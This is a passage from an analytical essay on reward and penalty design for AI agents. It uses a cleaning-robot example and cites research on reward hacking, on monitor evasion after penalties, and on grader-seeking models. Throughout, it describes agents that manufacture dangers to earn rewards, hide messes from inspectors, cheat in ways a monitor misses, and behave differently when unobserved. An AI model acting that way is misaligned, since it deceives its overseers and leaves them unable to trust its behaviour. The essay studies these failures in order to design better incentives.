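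A robot can also create dangers to earn rewards for preventing them. Suppose the designer takes a new inaction baseline at the start of each shift. At the end of one shift, the robot puts a bucket where it will fall at step 3 of the next shift, then moves it away at step 2 and earns 4 for preventing the fall. Unlike the robot that spills just before a reset, this one never makes a mess, so an inspector has nothing to find. Neither a state score nor a single baseline covering both shifts would reward this.

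### Concealment

So far we have assumed, in setting the charge, that somebody sees every spill. Now suppose the robot spills something by accident at step 3, and nobody knows whose mess it is. At step 4 it can mop up the puddle or pull a rug over it, and then it waits. The rug hides the puddle permanently four times in five. Otherwise, somebody sees the puddle at once and traces it to the robot. Mopping up also reveals the spill, because the robot's mop logs every cleaning.

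Under the charge, mopping up scores 1 − 2 = −1. Hiding the puddle scores 0.2 × −2 = −0.4 on average, so the robot does better by hiding it.

Write c for the charge and d for the chance that somebody discovers a hidden puddle. Mopping up is better when 1 − c > −dc, or

c < 1/(1 − d).

At d = 0.2, the charge has to be below 1.25, but it also has to be above 1, or the robot can profit by spilling on purpose and mopping up. This narrow range shrinks to nothing as d approaches zero. By the earlier calculation, fines should be larger where tracing is weak, but larger fines also make hiding more attractive.

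The designer can instead set a lower penalty for a mess that the robot reveals. If that penalty stays at 2, the penalty for a hidden mess has to be above 5 to make mopping up worthwhile. If people discover only one hidden puddle in a hundred, the penalty for hiding one has to be above 100, and a robot blamed by mistake receives that penalty too.

Under the state score, the robot loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average over the last three steps if it hides the puddle, and nothing more if it mops up. Mopping up is therefore better by 0.6, compared with 3 when everyone can see the puddle. If mopping up takes 0.7 more effort than moving a rug, the robot hides the puddle. The inaction baseline gives the same result.

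The rules that don't penalize the robot for spilling give it no reason to hide a spill, because it earns 1 for mopping up and nothing for covering the spill with the rug. These rules also fail to encourage care, but a penalty that makes the robot carry the bucket slowly also gives it a reason to hide any spill. Hospitals that recorded infections patients caught there as present on admission had a similar incentive.

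Experiments on language models show that penalizing detected misconduct can leave misconduct that is harder to see. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained models with a monitor that recognized some kinds of cheating but not others. When they penalized the cheating the monitor flagged, the model stopped doing it, but in one setting it then cheated on about 26% of attempts in a way the monitor missed. Somebody relying on the monitor could have concluded that the model was honest. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

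Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties would have this effect, so their experiment shows that the problem can occur, but they didn't measure how often it does in practice. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks received safety training on chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave when working as an agent, so those tests alone would have missed this.

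Ward and colleagues propose leaving the monitor's verdict out of the reward. Their method lets flagged attempts keep their reward but confines what the model learns from them to added parameters, which the researchers remove after training. The model then gains nothing by evading the monitor. In the setting where penalties had left 26% of attempts dishonest, this reduced cheating of all kinds to almost zero. Like separate credit, the method changes what the model learns from a reward, not the size of the reward. It can still fail if the effect of training the added parameters on detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating, and it sometimes leaves the model worse at its task.

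### Harm done through others

Suppose the robot asks a helper at step 1 to carry an overfull bucket. The helper spills it at step 2, and the robot mops up at step 3. Plain payment gives the robot 1 for this and nothing for leaving the helper alone. The state score gives −1, because it counts the mess regardless of who spilled the bucket.

The inaction baseline also gives −1 if the designer works out what the helper would have done if nobody had asked. If the designer instead replays what the helper actually did, the robot earns 4, as it did for jostling a diner.

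Removing the stake gives the robot no reward for asking, as long as the designer also leaves out the robot's influence through the helper. Separate credit gives it no reward for asking either, because asking earns nothing at step 1.

The penalty depends on which causal paths the designer counts. Richens and colleagues distinguish total harm, which includes everything that follows from an action, from direct harm, which excludes effects that pass through other agents. If the robot had not asked, the floor would have stayed dry, so its total harm is one mess and it scores 1 − 2 = −1. Its direct harm is zero because its effect on the floor passed through the helper. If the designer penalizes only direct harm, the robot scores 1.

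Penalizing direct harm covers a robot that tips over a bucket just before another robot would have, but not one that prompts another robot to tip it over. Penalizing total harm covers the second case but not the first. Penalizing whichever is larger covers both, but it also penalizes a robot that knocks over one glass to make a colleague stop before hitting a tray of ten.

Splitting the penalty among the participants can also reward a robot for causing harm and then remedying it. If the designer splits a penalty of 2 equally among three robots that took part in a spill, the one that mops up loses 0.67 and gains 1, for a net gain of 0.33. Giving each robot the full penalty prevents this.

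The robot might also say nothing while another robot carries a full bucket toward a wet patch. This is the prevention case with the other robot in place of the shelf, so each rule gives the same result as it did there. Under the charge, the result depends on whether the default is silence or a warning.

Philosophers call this the problem of omission. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. Richens and colleagues say that she hasn't harmed him, because the natural default is that she gives him nothing. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. By the same reasoning, a bystander with no duty of care doesn't harm a patient by failing to treat them, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does. Beckers and colleagues agree that failing to benefit somebody isn't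 enough for harm, and they also use the default to tell the two apart. A designer who wants robots to warn each other therefore has to make warning part of the robots' job.

Sharing the penalty can remove the incentive to warn. Suppose a warning would prevent a mess that lasts one step, and nine robots divide the state score equally. Each robot would gain 0.11 by giving the warning, so if the effort reduces its reward by 0.2, none of them gives one. If each robot receives the full penalty, the warning is worth 1 to each of them.

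AI agents can neglect a shared problem even when nobody has divided a reward between them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

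The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for the next two, but only 1 and 5 points for the other two. Records of the agents' work showed that teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap across the models from 24 points to 4. Agents often kept to their assigned part of the job, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility.

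That adjustment is statistical, so it can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, but the experiments with different team structures support that explanation. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Naming one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped most of the models, and combining this with a written safety specification worked most reliably. Under the harm definitions, the safety lead is an agent whose default action is to fix the problem.

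The evidence was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. None of the agents earned anything for repairing harm, so these results show only that agents can permit harm without profiting from it, which none of the calculations above would predict.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

Those calculations assume a robot that finds the highest-scoring actions and takes them. Most of the formal results make a similar assumption. The theorem on reward shaping is about which policies are optimal, not which ones a learner will reach in a given amount of training. The results on control incentives and path-specific objectives are also about optimal agents.

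Trained agents can fall short of the optimum. In 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents that approximated their reward with a neural network caused 0.12 side effects per episode on the vase board and 0.22 on the box board, while agents using the exact method caused none. Falling short can also have a good result, as when the model kept answering honestly although its reward favoured deliberate errors.

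A negative number in the table is therefore a reason to expect trouble if training goes on long enough, though the trouble may not appear. A positive number doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent can score well in training while learning to pursue something else. In a well-known example, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

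In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this in which a model learns to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that graders reward a certain style of code and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents implied graders reward, the model is putting the grader's preferences first.

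In a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, this tendency grew from the early to the late versions, while the tendency to side with other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether the documents had implied that graders reward honesty or completed tasks.

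To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. The gap between the two copies on one feature of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The method therefore seems to detect a tendency to exploit rewards, at least when it is strong.

Two cleaning robots can behave identically under the same state score even though one has learned to keep the floor clean and the other to get good readings. Both mop up while an inspector is likely to look under the rug. At night, when there is no chance of an inspection, the first still mops up, but the second hides the mess under the rug. Penalizing the second robot whenever somebody catches it may not teach it to keep the floor clean, because training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes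 its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues warn.
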